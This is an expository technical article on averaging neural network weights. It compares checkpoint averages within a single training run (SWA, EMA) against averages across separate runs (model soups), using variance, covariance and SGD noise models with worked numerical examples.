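# Averaging neural network weights: independent training runs compared with checkpoints of a single run

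## What it means to average the weights of a network

Weight averaging merges several versions of a neural network into one by averaging the numbers inside them, called weights. The versions share an architecture, so each weight in one has a counterpart in the others, and the merged network uses the mean at each position. It is the same size as any of the originals and takes the same amount of compute to run. Practitioners mainly average either snapshots from different moments of one training run or the results of several separate runs. Both practices are usually justified on the grounds that averaging cancels noise. It cancels more noise when the versions' errors are more independent of one another, and the two practices differ a good deal in how independent those errors are.

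### How a network gets its weights

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. Large language models have billions of them. (Textbooks call some of these weights "biases", which are unrelated to the statistical bias discussed below.) Training is a search for weights that make the *loss* small. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the right answers. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer give the standard choices of loss in *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026). For numerical targets, it is often the mean squared difference between output and answer. For classification, it is often the cross-entropy, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability.

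The gradient of the loss is the direction in which it rises fastest, so the training program steps the other way. Computing the gradient over all the data at every step would cost too much. *Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) uses a small random batch of examples instead:

new weights = old weights − η × (average gradient over the batch)

The factor η is the *learning rate*, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes as a multiplier on each adjustment. If it is too large, training can diverge; if it is very small, training is slow. The batch gradient equals the gradient on all the data on average, but differs from it on any particular draw by an amount called the *gradient noise*. Bigger batches have less noise, and Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, model its variance as inversely proportional to batch size. Many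 networks train with more elaborate methods, such as Adam, which adapts the step size during training, but these also use batches and so have gradient noise too.

A *run* is one complete training process, determined by its starting weights, the order of its data, its hyperparameters (settings chosen in advance, such as the learning rate and batch size) and its random seed. The *random seed* is the number that starts the program's random-number generator, and what it controls varies between projects. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), a study of language models trained from scratch, the seed controls the initial weights and the shuffling of the data, and the experimenters could change either one separately. A *checkpoint* is a copy of all the weights at one moment of a run, and a long run produces many of them.

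*Fine-tuning* is training that starts from the weights of an already trained network, the base model, instead of random numbers, and adapts those weights to a particular task. Several fine-tuning runs can share a starting point and differ in everything that follows. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) treat the fine-tuning seed, which determines data order, as one hyperparameter among others.

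### Three kinds of average

*Stochastic weight averaging* (SWA) averages checkpoints taken at regular intervals from the later part of a run, counting each equally. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues named the method and applied it to deep networks in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (2018). They trace the idea to work on simpler optimisation problems by Ruppert in 1988 and by Polyak and Juditsky in 1992.

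An *exponential moving average* (EMA) is a running average that the program updates as training proceeds. Each new set of weights enters with a small share, and everything older shrinks by a constant factor, so the influence of any one moment fades without ever quite vanishing. In the form that Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024), in *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*, study, the average sits outside the training loop, and the run takes exactly the path it would have taken anyway. (Some other methods feed the average back into training as a "teacher" for the run, which is a different use.)

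A *model soup*, a name coined by Wortsman and colleagues, averages the final weights of separate runs that fine-tune the same base model with different hyperparameters or seeds. It is the best-known kind of *cross-run average*, while SWA and EMA are the best-known kinds of *single-run average*.

In practice, methods don't always fit these definitions neatly. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose released weights are an average of the last six checkpoints of pre-training, about 1.6 billion tokens (word fragments) of training text apart. The report presents this as a style of SWA, but recent checkpoints count for more than older ones, as in an EMA. *Trajectory Soup* (Huang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) combines the two families by averaging checkpoints within each of several runs and then averaging the results across runs. It calls these steps intra-trajectory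 and inter-trajectory merging.

### Averaging weights and averaging predictions

An older way to combine networks is a *prediction ensemble*, which keeps all the networks, runs each one on the same input, and averages their outputs, either as probabilities or as the raw scores from which each network computes probabilities. Like most of the literature, *BUMP* (2026) distinguishes ensembling, which combines outputs, from "model merging", which combines weights and includes both SWA and model soups.

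Write f(x; w) for the output of a network with weights w on input x. For two networks, the ensemble computes

½ f(x; w₁) + ½ f(x; w₂)

and weight averaging computes

f(x; ½w₁ + ½w₂)

Averaging the outputs of two networks requires two forward passes, while averaging their weights requires only one. An ensemble of k networks needs k times as much memory and computation as a single network each time it is used, whereas a weight average needs the same amount regardless of k. For a model that serves a great many requests, that difference alone can be enough reason to choose weight averaging.

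The two formulas agree if f is a linear function of its weights, but neural networks are not linear in their weights. For example, a toy network with two weights, a and b, and output a × b × x outputs x when both weights are 1 and also when both are −1. An ensemble of these two networks also outputs x, but averaging their weights sets both to 0, so the merged network outputs 0 for every input.

When the members' weights are close together, the weight-averaged network's output can stay close to the average of the members' outputs. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, show that the gap between the two shrinks with the square of the members' distance from their average. Arguments about weight averaging often rely on the well-understood statistics of averaging predictions, which is justified only where this gap is small.

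### Bias, variance and covariance

If a team trains the same network many times with the same recipe, changing only the random seed, each run ends with slightly different weights. Any one quantity, such as the network's output on a certain photograph or the value of one weight, will vary around an average across the runs. The distance from that average to the correct value is the recipe's *bias*, and the mean squared distance of the individual runs from the average is its *variance*. The expected squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance. When the quantity is a prediction, any randomness in the correct answers adds a further term.

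Averaging can only work on the variance. If every repetition puts the photograph's score ten points too high, so does their mean.

The split between bias and variance depends on what one imagines repeating. Bandeira and colleagues, like most textbooks, imagine drawing a fresh training set each time, so the quirks of any one dataset count as variance. Ramé and colleagues let both the data and the training configuration vary. A team with a single dataset can change only the configuration and the seed, so the quirks of its data affect every run and count as bias. *Shared bias*, the error common to every run of a training procedure, is bias in this last sense.

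Variance describes a single network, but the error of an average also depends on whether its members err together. If one member is 3 too high and another is 1 too low, their average is only 1 too high. If both are 3 too high, so is their average, and adding the second member has not reduced the error. The *covariance* of two members is the product of their deviations from their own averages, averaged over the imagined repetitions. It is positive if the two tend to miss in the same direction and zero if there is no such tendency. *Correlation* is covariance rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

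The familiar rule is that averaging M members divides the variance by M. It holds when the members are equally noisy and their errors are uncorrelated. The second condition is the *noise-independence assumption*. (Strictly, independence is more than the rule requires, since zero correlation is enough.)

### A run at the bottom of a bowl

Near a minimum, the loss of a network is shaped roughly like a bowl. For a network with a single weight, moving the weight a distance w from the minimum adds ½hw² to the loss, where h is the *curvature*, a measure of how steeply the loss rises. Moving 0.1 from the minimum adds 0.5 to the loss if the curvature is 100, but only 0.005 if it is 1. A real network has a different curvature in each direction, so its bowl is more like a long trough with steep sides and a gently sloping floor.

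*Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how SGD moves a single weight in this bowl. Each step removes a fixed fraction of the weight's distance from the bottom, equal to the learning rate times the curvature, and adds a new random kick from the gradient noise. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, each step removes a tenth of the distance and adds a new kick. Far from the bottom, the pull toward it is much stronger than the kicks, so the weight moves steadily downhill. Near the bottom there is very little pull, but the kicks are as strong as before.

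So the run never settles. Mandt and colleagues write that SGD at a constant learning rate moves toward an optimum and then "bounces around its vicinity", because noise in the gradients keeps pushing the weights around. The weights return quickly along directions where the loss is steep, but the same noise carries them further along shallow directions, and they take much longer to come back. Each checkpoint records the weights at one moment, and the scatter of checkpoints around the centre of this movement is the *within-run noise*.

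With a lower learning rate, noise disturbs the weights less, but the descent is slower. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains the trade-off by noting that progress per step is proportional to the learning rate, while the error added by noise is proportional to its square.

The bowl models only one region of the loss surface. Mandt and colleagues assume that the run has already reached a region where the quadratic shape fits, and they warn that the early phase of training often violates their assumptions. A network's full loss surface has many low regions, and nothing in the bowl model guarantees that two runs will end up in the same one.

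### The question

The usual argument for averaging is that there is some ideal set of weights, each member of the average is a noisy copy of it, and the noise cancels in the mean. Put that way, the argument assumes that all members are independent copies of the same ideal weights, whether they come from one run or many.

If two checkpoints of one run are saved close together, their weights are mostly the same. Saving them further apart makes their short-term fluctuations less alike, but may do little about effects fixed early in the run by its starting weights or the order of its data. Huang and colleagues separate out *run-level error*, the part of the randomness that differs between runs but is shared by all the later checkpoints of any one run. If the loss surface were a perfect bowl and training time were unlimited, there would be no run-level error, because the weights would eventually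 stop depending on where they started. In a direction where the bowl is very shallow, that can take longer than the training does.

Ramé and colleagues argue that checkpoints of a single run are highly correlated, and so less suitable for averaging, because they share their initialisation, hyperparameters, batch order and noise, and differ only in the number of training steps. This argument is based on where the checkpoints come from. Their actual correlation must be measured, and it depends on how far apart they are and on the learning rate.

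Separate runs do not meet the argument's assumptions either. They usually share their training data and architecture, and model soups also share a base model, so some of their errors will coincide. Separate runs also may not be copies of one target, a problem that is unlikely for checkpoints a few steps apart. Two runs from different random starts can settle in different bowls of the loss surface, and the toy network with weights of 1 and −1 shows that the point halfway between two good solutions can be a bad one.

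Both kinds of variation can be measured. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained ten language models that differed only in their random starting weights and ten that differed only in data order. They compared the spread of benchmark scores across those runs with the spread from checkpoint to checkpoint within a run. The comparison uses scores rather than weights, but it separates the two sources of variation that the usual argument treats as one.

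Adding a checkpoint from an existing run takes some storage, while adding another run takes a whole training budget unless the team has already trained it. Wortsman and colleagues point out that this is common, because people search over hyperparameters and throw away all but the best result. A cross-run average could remove more error per member and still be a worse use of compute, so a fair comparison has to state which case applies. Huang and colleagues report results for two settings. In one, several short runs split the budget of a single long run, and in the other, every run gets the full length and total compute grows.

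## How correlated errors limit what averaging removes

If the members' errors tend to be in the same direction, they are not independent, and some of the variance remains no matter how many members are averaged.

### The variance of a correlated average

Take M members whose errors all have variance v, and suppose that any two of them have correlation r, which makes their covariance r·v. (An error here is a member's deviation from its own mean, so bias plays no part yet.) The error of the average is the sum of the M errors divided by M. Squaring that sum gives M² products. M of them multiply a member's error by itself, and each of these is v on average. The other M(M − 1) multiply the errors of two different members, and each is r·v on average. Dividing by M² gives

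variance of the average = [M·v + M(M − 1)·r·v] / M² = v·[r + (1 − r)/M]

With r = 0 this is the familiar v/M. With r = 1 it is v, and averaging achieves nothing. Some values in between, as multiples of v:

| Correlation r | 2 members | 10 members | 100 members | No limit on members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.505 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.901 | 0.90 |

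The last column is the floor, r·v. At a correlation of 0.5, going from one member to ten removes 45% of the original variance, and adding ninety more removes less than another 5% of it.

Each member's error can be written as the sum of a piece common to all members, with variance r·v, and a piece specific to that member, with variance (1 − r)·v. Averaging M members divides the variance from the specific pieces by M but leaves the common piece unchanged, which is why the floor is r·v.

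Another way to express the loss is as the number of uncorrelated members that would remove as much error when averaged. This number is M / [1 + (M − 1)·r], and it never exceeds 1/r. For checkpoints of one run, it is the *effective number of checkpoints*. Ten members with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 uncorrelated ones, and ten with a correlation of 0.9 to about 1.1. Even with a correlation of only 0.1, a hundred members are equivalent to about nine.

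Correlations usually vary from pair to pair, but the formula still holds if r is the mean correlation over all pairs and the members are equally noisy. That mean can be negative, in which case the members' errors tend to have opposite signs and the error variance of the average is below v/M.

Huang and colleagues prove that equal weighting is best when all members have the same variance and every pair has the same correlation. It can be a poor choice when one member is much noisier than another. An equal average of two independent members with variances 1 and 3 has a variance of 1, no better than the less noisy member alone. Weights of ¾ and ¼, in inverse proportion to the variances, reduce the variance to 0.75.

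### Shared bias, run-level error and within-run noise

A single r hides where the correlation comes from. In their theory of *Trajectory Soup*, Huang and colleagues separate its sources by writing the weights of each checkpoint as a sum:

checkpoint = best weights + shared offset + run offset + fluctuation

The shared offset produces shared bias. The run offset produces run-level error and averages to zero across runs. The fluctuation produces within-run noise and averages to zero within a run.

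They convert these distances into loss using the bowl model, with one minimum for all the runs. The *expected excess loss* is the expected loss above that minimum. In any one direction, it equals half the curvature times the sum of two quantities: the squared distance from the minimum to the average position, and the variance around that position.

The law of total variance splits the variance of a checkpoint further, into the average variance within a run and the variance between the centres of different runs. The excess loss of one checkpoint therefore has three non-negative parts: B from the shared bias, W from within-run noise and R from run-level error.

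If a single-run average has K checkpoints and an effective number of Kₑ, it divides W by Kₑ and leaves R alone, because every one of its checkpoints carries the same run offset. An average across N independent runs draws a new run offset and a new fluctuation from each, so it divides both W and R by N. The last column below works these formulas for W = 0.6 and R = 0.4, leaving B out:

| Final model | Expected excess loss | Example |
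|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint | B + W + R | 1.00 |
| Single-run average | B + W/Kₑ + R | 0.52 if Kₑ = 5 |
| Average of N end points | B + W/N + R/N | 0.10 if N = 10 |
| Average at both levels | B + W/(N·Kₑ) + R/N | 0.052 if N = 10 and Kₑ = 5 |

(The theorem takes the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss from each run where the table has end points. The variance algebra is the same.)

Averaging unlimited effective checkpoints from a single run would still leave an excess loss of 0.40, all of it run-level error. This is the floor r·v again. Two checkpoints of one run share 0.4 of their total variance of 1, so their errors have a correlation of 0.4 even if their fluctuations are uncorrelated. Putting r = 0.4 and M = 5 into the first formula gives 0.52, as in the table.

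In this example, averaging the end points of three full runs leaves 0.33 of the error, which is less than any single-run average can reach. This result depends on run-level error being a large share of the total. If instead W = 0.95 and R = 0.05, twenty effective checkpoints of one run leave just under 0.10, slightly less than ten independent end points do, with a tenth of the training compute. Theory alone is not enough to determine which kind of average is better without measurements of W, R and the effective number of checkpoints.

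### The bias term can move too

B stands for the bias throughout the table, but its value is not the same in every row. Runs in a cross-run average often follow different recipes, and each recipe can have its own systematic offset from the minimum. Averaging two recipes cancels these offsets if they are equal and opposite, but does not help if they are in the same direction. Huang and colleagues note that they do not treat every change of recipe as zero-mean noise.

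Adding checkpoints can also increase the bias, because the added checkpoints may come from earlier in training or have a higher validation loss than the first few. A single-run average beats the run's best checkpoint exactly when the within-run term falls by more than the bias rises. To illustrate the trade-off, Huang and colleagues suppose that bias grows in proportion to (K − 1)² and that the checkpoints' fluctuations are uncorrelated. With a growth constant of 0.01 and W = 0.6, the best single-run average has three or four checkpoints. With ten runs, the best choice is only two from each, because averaging across runs has already removed most of the within-run noise. A different assumption about how bias grows would give different counts.

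Run length matters for the same reason. The ten end points in the example come from ten full-length runs. If ten runs split the training budget of one, each stops after a tenth of the training, when its bias is probably larger. Before counting that added bias, the average of the short runs has an advantage of 0.42 (0.52 minus 0.10) over a single-run average with five effective checkpoints. The single-run average is better if shortening the runs adds more than 0.42 to the bias, assuming W and R stay the same, though they can also change with run length. Huang and colleagues write all the terms as functions of length and describe the result as "a loss-accounting identity rather than an allocation rule". They expect long runs to be the better use of the budget early in training, and splitting to be better once a long run has stopped improving much.

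These results are exact under the assumptions of the bowl model. All the runs and their averages must lie in the region where one quadratic bowl fits the loss, a condition that separately trained networks can easily fail. The run offset must also stay constant across the checkpoints in the average. A slow drift within a run acts like run-level error over a short window and partly averages out over a long enough one. The theory concerns validation loss, and a lower loss need not mean a higher score on any particular benchmark.

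### From weights to predictions

A lemma by Ramé and colleagues connects the bowl model, which describes weights, to the usual statistics of averaging, which describe predictions. According to the lemma, the weight-averaged network's output equals the average of the members' outputs, apart from a gap of order Δ², where Δ is the largest distance between any member's weights and the averaged weights.

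The proof expands each member's output around the averaged weights. To a first approximation, a small change in the weights changes the output proportionally. The members' deviations from their average weights sum to zero, so averaging the outputs cancels these first-order changes and leaves only terms of order Δ². The same holds for the loss.

In the toy network with output a × b × x, suppose one member's weights are both c + d and the other's are both c − d. Their average output is (c² + d²)·x, and the weight-averaged network outputs c²·x, so the gap is d²·x. If one member's weights are both 1.1 and the other's are both 0.9, the gap is 0.01x, or 1% of the weight-averaged network's output. If the weights are 1 and −1 instead, the weight-averaged network outputs 0, so the gap is the members' entire average output, x.

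With the lemma in place, Ramé and colleagues take a known result for prediction ensembles and apply it to weight averages. For squared error, with M members drawn from the same distribution of training procedures, the expected test error of the weight average is the mean over test examples of

bias² + (1/M)·var + ((M − 1)/M)·cov

plus a remainder of order Δ², which they call the *locality* term. Substituting r·var for cov turns the two middle terms into var·[r + (1 − r)/M], the formula for correlated errors.

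The average has the same bias as a single member, where bias is taken over all the training procedures. Ramé and colleagues show that this bias grows when the relation between inputs and answers changes after training. Their example is ColoredMNIST, a set of coloured digits in which colour correlates with the label during training and the correlation reverses in testing. Every network that relies on colour makes the same mistake, so averaging them cannot correct it.

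The variance tends to be large for inputs unlike the training data, because the training examples do little to constrain the network's output on them. Under simplifying assumptions that hold for very wide networks, Ramé and colleagues derive a formula in which variance increases with a measure of distance between training and test inputs. This is a reason to expect averaging to help more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones.

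If all members make the same predictions, the covariance equals the variance, and the average is no better than any single member. Ignoring locality, averaging M members improves on a single member by (M − 1)/M times the difference between variance and covariance. Two members give half of the maximum gain and ten give 90%, so beyond that point, finding less correlated members helps more than adding more members.

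But members that make very different predictions often have very different weights, which increases the locality term. Ensembles that average predictions do not face this trade-off. In practice, Ramé and colleagues do not require the weights to be close, only that the loss stay low along the straight lines between members' weights.

The proof of the decomposition assumes identically distributed members. Checkpoints of one run in their original order do not meet this condition, because each has had more training than the one before. Ramé and colleagues therefore relabel them in random order, so that each label can refer to a checkpoint from anywhere in the chosen stretch of the run. This leaves the average unchanged. The bias then depends on the whole stretch, and it increases if the stretch begins too early. They give the example of a method that averages everything from the hundredth batch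 onward, starting before the network has had time to fit its training data.

### What independent runs still share

Separate runs usually share their training data, architecture and objective, and in a model soup they also share the base model. Calling these runs "independent" means that, with the shared elements fixed, knowing one run's error doesn't help predict another's.

Each element the runs share can push them all toward the same mistake. If the training set contains a thousand wrongly labelled photographs, every run learns from those labels. A shared architecture limits which functions any of the runs can represent. An objective that differs slightly from what its designers want will steer every run toward the same wrong target. Ramé and colleagues argue that a shared pretrained starting point influences both the bias and the variance of the fine-tuned networks, because it supplies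 the features from which they all begin.

Whether this common error counts as bias or as correlation again depends on whether we imagine redrawing the dataset. Suppose that redrawing the dataset contributes 0.3 to a network's variance and changing the seed contributes 0.7. If we imagine a new dataset at each repetition, with all M runs trained on it, the runs have a correlation of 0.3, and averaging cannot reduce the variance below 0.3. If we treat the dataset as fixed, the runs are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 0.7, and the error due to the dataset is part of the bias. In both cases, adding more runs on the same data does not remove that error.

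A team can turn some of the error that all runs share into error that differs between runs by varying its source from run to run. Ramé and colleagues average runs that use different splits of the data and, in some experiments, different training objectives. Huang and colleagues vary data order, learning rate, batch size, schedule and optimiser, but keep the data mixture the same in every branch. Large variations can move a run so far from the others that the average performs worse than the individual runs.

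Selecting runs can also reintroduce correlation. Choosing the best checkpoints separately within each run preserves independence. Huang and colleagues note that if the choice in one run depends on the others, covariance between runs can remain, and the formulas that divide by N no longer apply as they stand. Greedy model soup makes such dependent choices because it accepts a run only if adding it to those already accepted improves validation accuracy.

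### Common errors when training data repeat

Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, make the same separation for models trained for many *epochs*, or complete passes over a fixed dataset. Their theory covers prediction ensembles of simplified networks, in which a random first layer stays fixed and training adjusts only the weights after it. The E members have different random first layers but see the same examples, in the same order, in every epoch.

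Yang and colleagues define the self term as a member's expected squared error, and the cross term as the expected product of two different members' errors on the same input. Leaving aside unpredictable noise in the test labels, the ensemble's loss is

cross + (self − cross)/E

In the notation of Ramé and colleagues, self is bias² + var and cross is bias² + cov, so this is their decomposition without the locality term. Because cross combines bias and covariance, two trained models and a labelled test set are enough to estimate the floor, by multiplying the models' errors on each example and taking the mean. If the mean squared error is 1.0 and the mean product is 0.6, ten such models would be expected to reach 0.64, and adding more would not bring the error below 0.6.

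Noise in the training labels is random, but averaging may not reduce the error it causes if all members share the same labels. Yang and colleagues draw the noise once for each example, so it is the same for every member and adds equally to the self and cross equations. If each member had its own noisy copy of the labels, the noise would add directly only to the self equation, and averaging could reduce it.

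When all members read the examples in the same order, the effects of that order are part of the cross term. If each member instead shuffles the data independently, two members rarely see the same example at the same update. Yang and colleagues estimate the overlap at about one in T, where T is the number of updates per epoch, but they offer this as a heuristic and leave a full analysis of reshuffling for later work.

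Yang and colleagues also compared a common data order with independent shuffles on small language models, using 20 members for each arrangement and 20 million tokens of text. An epoch takes 152 updates, so by the heuristic, independently shuffled runs would see an example at the same update less than 1% of the time. In both arrangements, the part of the loss that averaging could remove fell roughly as 1/E, where E is the number of members. The team fitted a separate loss floor for each arrangement because even an infinite ensemble with one common data order keeps whatever error that order causes.

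The part of the error that averaging can remove was nearly constant for the first 1,000 updates, then grew about tenfold by the fortieth epoch. In a special case of the theory, where each model has as many trainable weights as training examples, the self term keeps growing late in training while the cross term stays bounded. The late growth is therefore variance between members, which averaging reduces. A correlation between runs' errors measured under one training schedule may not hold for a longer or shorter one.

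Weight averaging might not bring the same gains. The language models in these ensembles started from different random weights, so they may not be as close as the lemma requires. Yang and colleagues averaged the models' raw scores instead, which avoids the problem.

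## Correlation between checkpoints of one run

Checkpoints of one run can be strongly correlated even when the errors in different batches' gradients are independent, because each step starts from the weights that the last step produced. Similarly, a bank balance can stay close to the previous day's even when deposits and withdrawals are unrelated from day to day. Arguments for averaging the checkpoints of one run often confuse this independence of gradient noise with independence of weight errors, which are the checkpoints' deviations from the run's centre.

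### How independent noise produces correlated weights

In one direction of the bowl, let w be the distance from the minimum, λ the curvature and η the learning rate. The true gradient is λw. The batch gradient is λw + ε, where ε is gradient noise with mean zero and variance σ², independent at every step. One step of SGD is then

new w = w − η(λw + ε) = (1 − ηλ)w − ηε

For ηλ between 0 and 1, each step keeps a fraction 1 − ηλ of the old error and adds a kick with variance η²σ². The variance v eventually stops changing, because each step removes as much as it adds. Solving v = (1 − ηλ)²v + η²σ² gives the *stationary variance*:

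v = ησ² / [λ(2 − ηλ)]

When two errors are k steps apart, a fraction (1 − ηλ)^k of the earlier error remains in the later one. The rest comes from kicks between the two steps, so it is independent of the earlier error. The correlation between the two errors is therefore (1 − ηλ)^k.

If ηλ = 0.1, errors ten steps apart have a correlation of 0.35, and errors 44 steps apart have a correlation below 0.01. If ηλ = 0.0001, errors 100 steps apart still have a correlation of 0.99. The gradient noise is equally independent from step to step in both cases.

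Mandt and colleagues derive the same behaviour for all directions at once by modelling SGD in continuous time as an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a standard model of a particle that a spring pulls toward a centre while random kicks push it about. In one direction, their equation gives v = ησ²/(2λ), which agrees with the formula here when ηλ is small. Their derivation assumes a quadratic loss, a small learning rate and noise of the same strength throughout the region.

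### What a window of steps is worth

Optimisation theorists call the weights after each step *iterates*, and a checkpoint is an iterate that someone has saved. For the average of n successive iterates, adding up the correlations of all the pairs gives

variance of the average = (v/n) × [1 + 2 × sum over k from 1 to n − 1 of (1 − k/n)(1 − ηλ)^k]

When n is many times larger than 1/(ηλ), the bracket approaches (2 − ηλ)/(ηλ). The effective number of checkpoints is then about n·ηλ/(2 − ηλ). Shorter windows need the full sum, which gives these values for a window of 1,000 steps:

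| ηλ | Correlation 100 steps apart | Steps until correlation is below 0.01 | Variance left after averaging | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00003 | 44 | 1.9% | 53 |
| 0.01 | 0.37 | about 460 | 18% | 5.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.90 | about 4,600 | 74% | 1.4 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | about 46,000 | 97% | 1.03 |

A network has both steep and flat directions, so a single run can match every row of this table at once. The same averaging window removes nearly all the noise along some directions and almost none along others.

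In this model, the correlation along flat directions matters because they contribute about as much to the expected loss as steep ones. A direction with curvature λ and stationary variance v adds ½λv = ησ²/[2(2 − ηλ)], which hardly depends on λ. The weights vary more along a flat direction, which offsets its lower curvature. The calculation assumes equal gradient noise in every direction and a run long enough to reach the stationary variance, and a real network may satisfy neither assumption.

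Suppose half of a network's directions have ηλ = 0.1 and the other half have ηλ = 0.0001. Averaging 1,000 steps leaves about half of the excess loss, so the effective number for the whole network is only about 2. Huang and colleagues define their effective number this way, weighting the covariance in each direction by its curvature. They note that interpreting it requires knowing both the correlations between checkpoints and the noise level of each one. Adding checkpoints that are less noisy than the first would also raise the effective number.

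Spacing the checkpoints further apart makes them less correlated but does not add information. Along a direction with ηλ = 0.1, all 1,000 iterates are worth 53 independent ones. Every tenth iterate gives an average worth 48, so the other 900 add very little. Every fiftieth gives 20 checkpoints that are almost uncorrelated, but their average is worth only 20. Wide spacing saves storage and time, but a team needs a longer window to remove more noise from the average.

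A higher learning rate also makes correlations fade sooner, because it raises ηλ in every direction. The price is that each iterate is noisier.

### Why a long enough average loses nothing

The strongest theoretical case for single-run averaging comes from a result known as *Polyak–Ruppert averaging*. Dividing the stationary variance by the effective number for a long window gives

variance of the average = σ²/(nλ²)

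The learning rate has cancelled out. This is also the variance that n independent measurements would give, even though the iterates are correlated.

Rearranging the SGD step shows why. It can be written as λw = −ε − (new w − w)/η. Averaging both sides over n steps, the individual changes in w add up to the total distance between the two ends of the window, so

average w = −(average ε)/λ − (last w − first w)/(ηλn)

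The noise is independent from step to step, so its average has variance σ²/n. The other term involves only the two ends of the window and becomes negligible as n grows, so the average of the correlated weights then depends almost entirely on the uncorrelated gradient noise.

A single noisy gradient, divided by the curvature, estimates the minimum's location with error variance σ²/λ². An equal-weight average of n such estimates would have variance σ²/(nλ²), the same as the long average of iterates, so the long average uses all the information in the batches. With η = 0.1 and λ = σ² = 1, one iterate has a variance of 0.053, about a nineteenth of the variance from a single gradient, because it already combines many recent batches. A thousand iterates are equivalent to only 53 independent ones, but each of those contains as much information as about 19 gradients, for a total of about 1,000.

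An older way to remove the noise is to shrink the learning rate toward zero on a schedule. *A Short Survey of Averaging Techniques in Stochastic Gradient Methods* (2026) gives the classical conditions that the learning rates must sum to infinity and their squares must have a finite sum. A rate proportional to 1/t at step t meets both conditions, but its performance depends heavily on the constant multiplying 1/t. With averaging, the run can take larger steps and still approach the best possible accuracy as the number of steps grows. Mandt and colleagues give a short proof that rescaling the gradients by any fixed matrix cannot make the average converge faster.

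They also derive a limit on how many independent samples SGD can produce for Bayesian sampling, which means drawing many plausible sets of weights instead of finding one best set. Under their assumptions, a sampler built on averaged iterates yields exactly one effectively independent sample per pass through the data, and no stochastic-gradient sampler of this family can yield more.

In this convex setting, averaging the steps of one long run leaves less variance than averaging the end points of several short runs with the same total compute. With the same numbers, averaging 1,000 steps of one run leaves a variance of 0.001, while averaging the end points of ten 100-step runs leaves 0.053/10, or about 0.005.

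Averaging the steps within each of the ten short runs as well would reduce the noise about as much as averaging the long run does. But each short run must repeat the descent from the starting weights. If the start is a distance of 1 from the minimum, this descent shifts every short run's average by 0.09, which adds 0.008 to the squared error. Averaging the ten runs together does not remove the shift, because they all share it. In the long run's average, the descent adds only 0.00008 to the squared error. Discarding the early steps would remove most of this error in both cases.

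The result requires a window much longer than 1/(ηλ). With ηλ = 0.0001 and a window of n = 1,000 steps, ηλn is only 0.1, so the formula multiplies the distance between the ends of the window by ten instead of shrinking it.

### When runs settle in different places

Polyak–Ruppert averaging works for a convex problem with a single minimum. All runs on such a problem eventually cover the same region, and the share of time spent in each part is the same from run to run. Averaging over one long enough run is then as good as averaging over many runs at one moment. A process with this property is *ergodic*.

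A training run may stay in one low region of the loss surface throughout and never reach the regions where other runs end up. Mandt and colleagues support their assumption that SGD settles around one optimum by noting that the time a noisy process takes to escape a minimum typically grows exponentially with the height of the surrounding barrier. Averaging the checkpoints of a run that stays in one region gives the centre of that region, rather than the mean of many centres that averaging separate runs would give.

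Suppose that each run in the numerical example settles around its own centre, that these centres have a variance of 0.01 across runs, and that the loss is low between them, since otherwise averaging the runs would be pointless. The 1,000-step average then has a variance of 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.011, and a longer run cannot reduce it below 0.01. Averaging the end points of the ten short runs gives a variance of (0.053 + 0.01)/10, or about 0.006. The short runs give the lower variance whenever the variance of the centres is above about 0.005, which is less than a tenth of the variance of a single iterate.

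A very flat direction can have a similar effect without any barrier. At ηλ = 0.0001, a run that starts at a distance of 1 from the minimum is on average still 0.90 away after 1,000 steps and 0.37 away after 10,000. This leftover distance is run-level error if the runs start from different weights, because it then differs between them. If they start from the same weights, it is a shared bias that neither kind of average removes.

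### Gradient noise that depends on the weights

*Iterate Averaging in the Quest for Best Test Error* (Granziol, Baskerville and colleagues, 2020) analyses averaging first with independent gradient noise and then without assuming independence. It treats each batch gradient as the gradient of the true loss plus a perturbation. In its example, a photograph of a dog, general features such as four legs and a snout push the weights in a useful direction, while features peculiar to that photograph push them elsewhere.

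With independent noise, they prove that the last iterate approaches the minimum exponentially fast on average but keeps a fixed amount of variance. For the average of all iterates, the variance shrinks toward zero, but the influence of the starting weights fades only in proportion to 1/n. They therefore recommend averaging only the later part of the run, which combines the advantages of both. With σ² as the noise variance of a single example and B as the batch size, their proof gives the average a variance of σ²/(Bnλ²), which is the Polyak–Ruppert result. (The theorem as printed has 1/λ in place of 1/λ².)

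Their more general model treats the perturbation as a random landscape on top of the true loss, so gradient noise becomes less similar as the distance between two sets of weights grows. The upper bound on the variance of the average has the same 1/n term as before, plus a term that depends on δ, the smallest distance between any two iterates in the average. This second term does not shrink as n grows. Averaging more iterates therefore gives the full benefit only if they are far enough apart for the δ term to be small.

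Granziol and colleagues argue that large networks easily achieve this separation, because random points in a space with very many dimensions are almost always far apart. The argument holds only if the number of weights is much larger than the logarithm of the number of training steps. The image classifier ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, so it would violate this condition only if the number of steps had more than ten million digits. A typical schedule has fewer than a million steps. They conclude that iterates must be well separated, and that high learning rates and less frequent averaging should help.

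This conclusion concerns correlation in the gradient noise. Checkpoints are also correlated because each step starts from the last, and the 1/n term already includes that correlation. Distance between checkpoints is not enough to remove it, because two checkpoints can be far apart along thousands of steep directions and still have almost the same error along a flat one.

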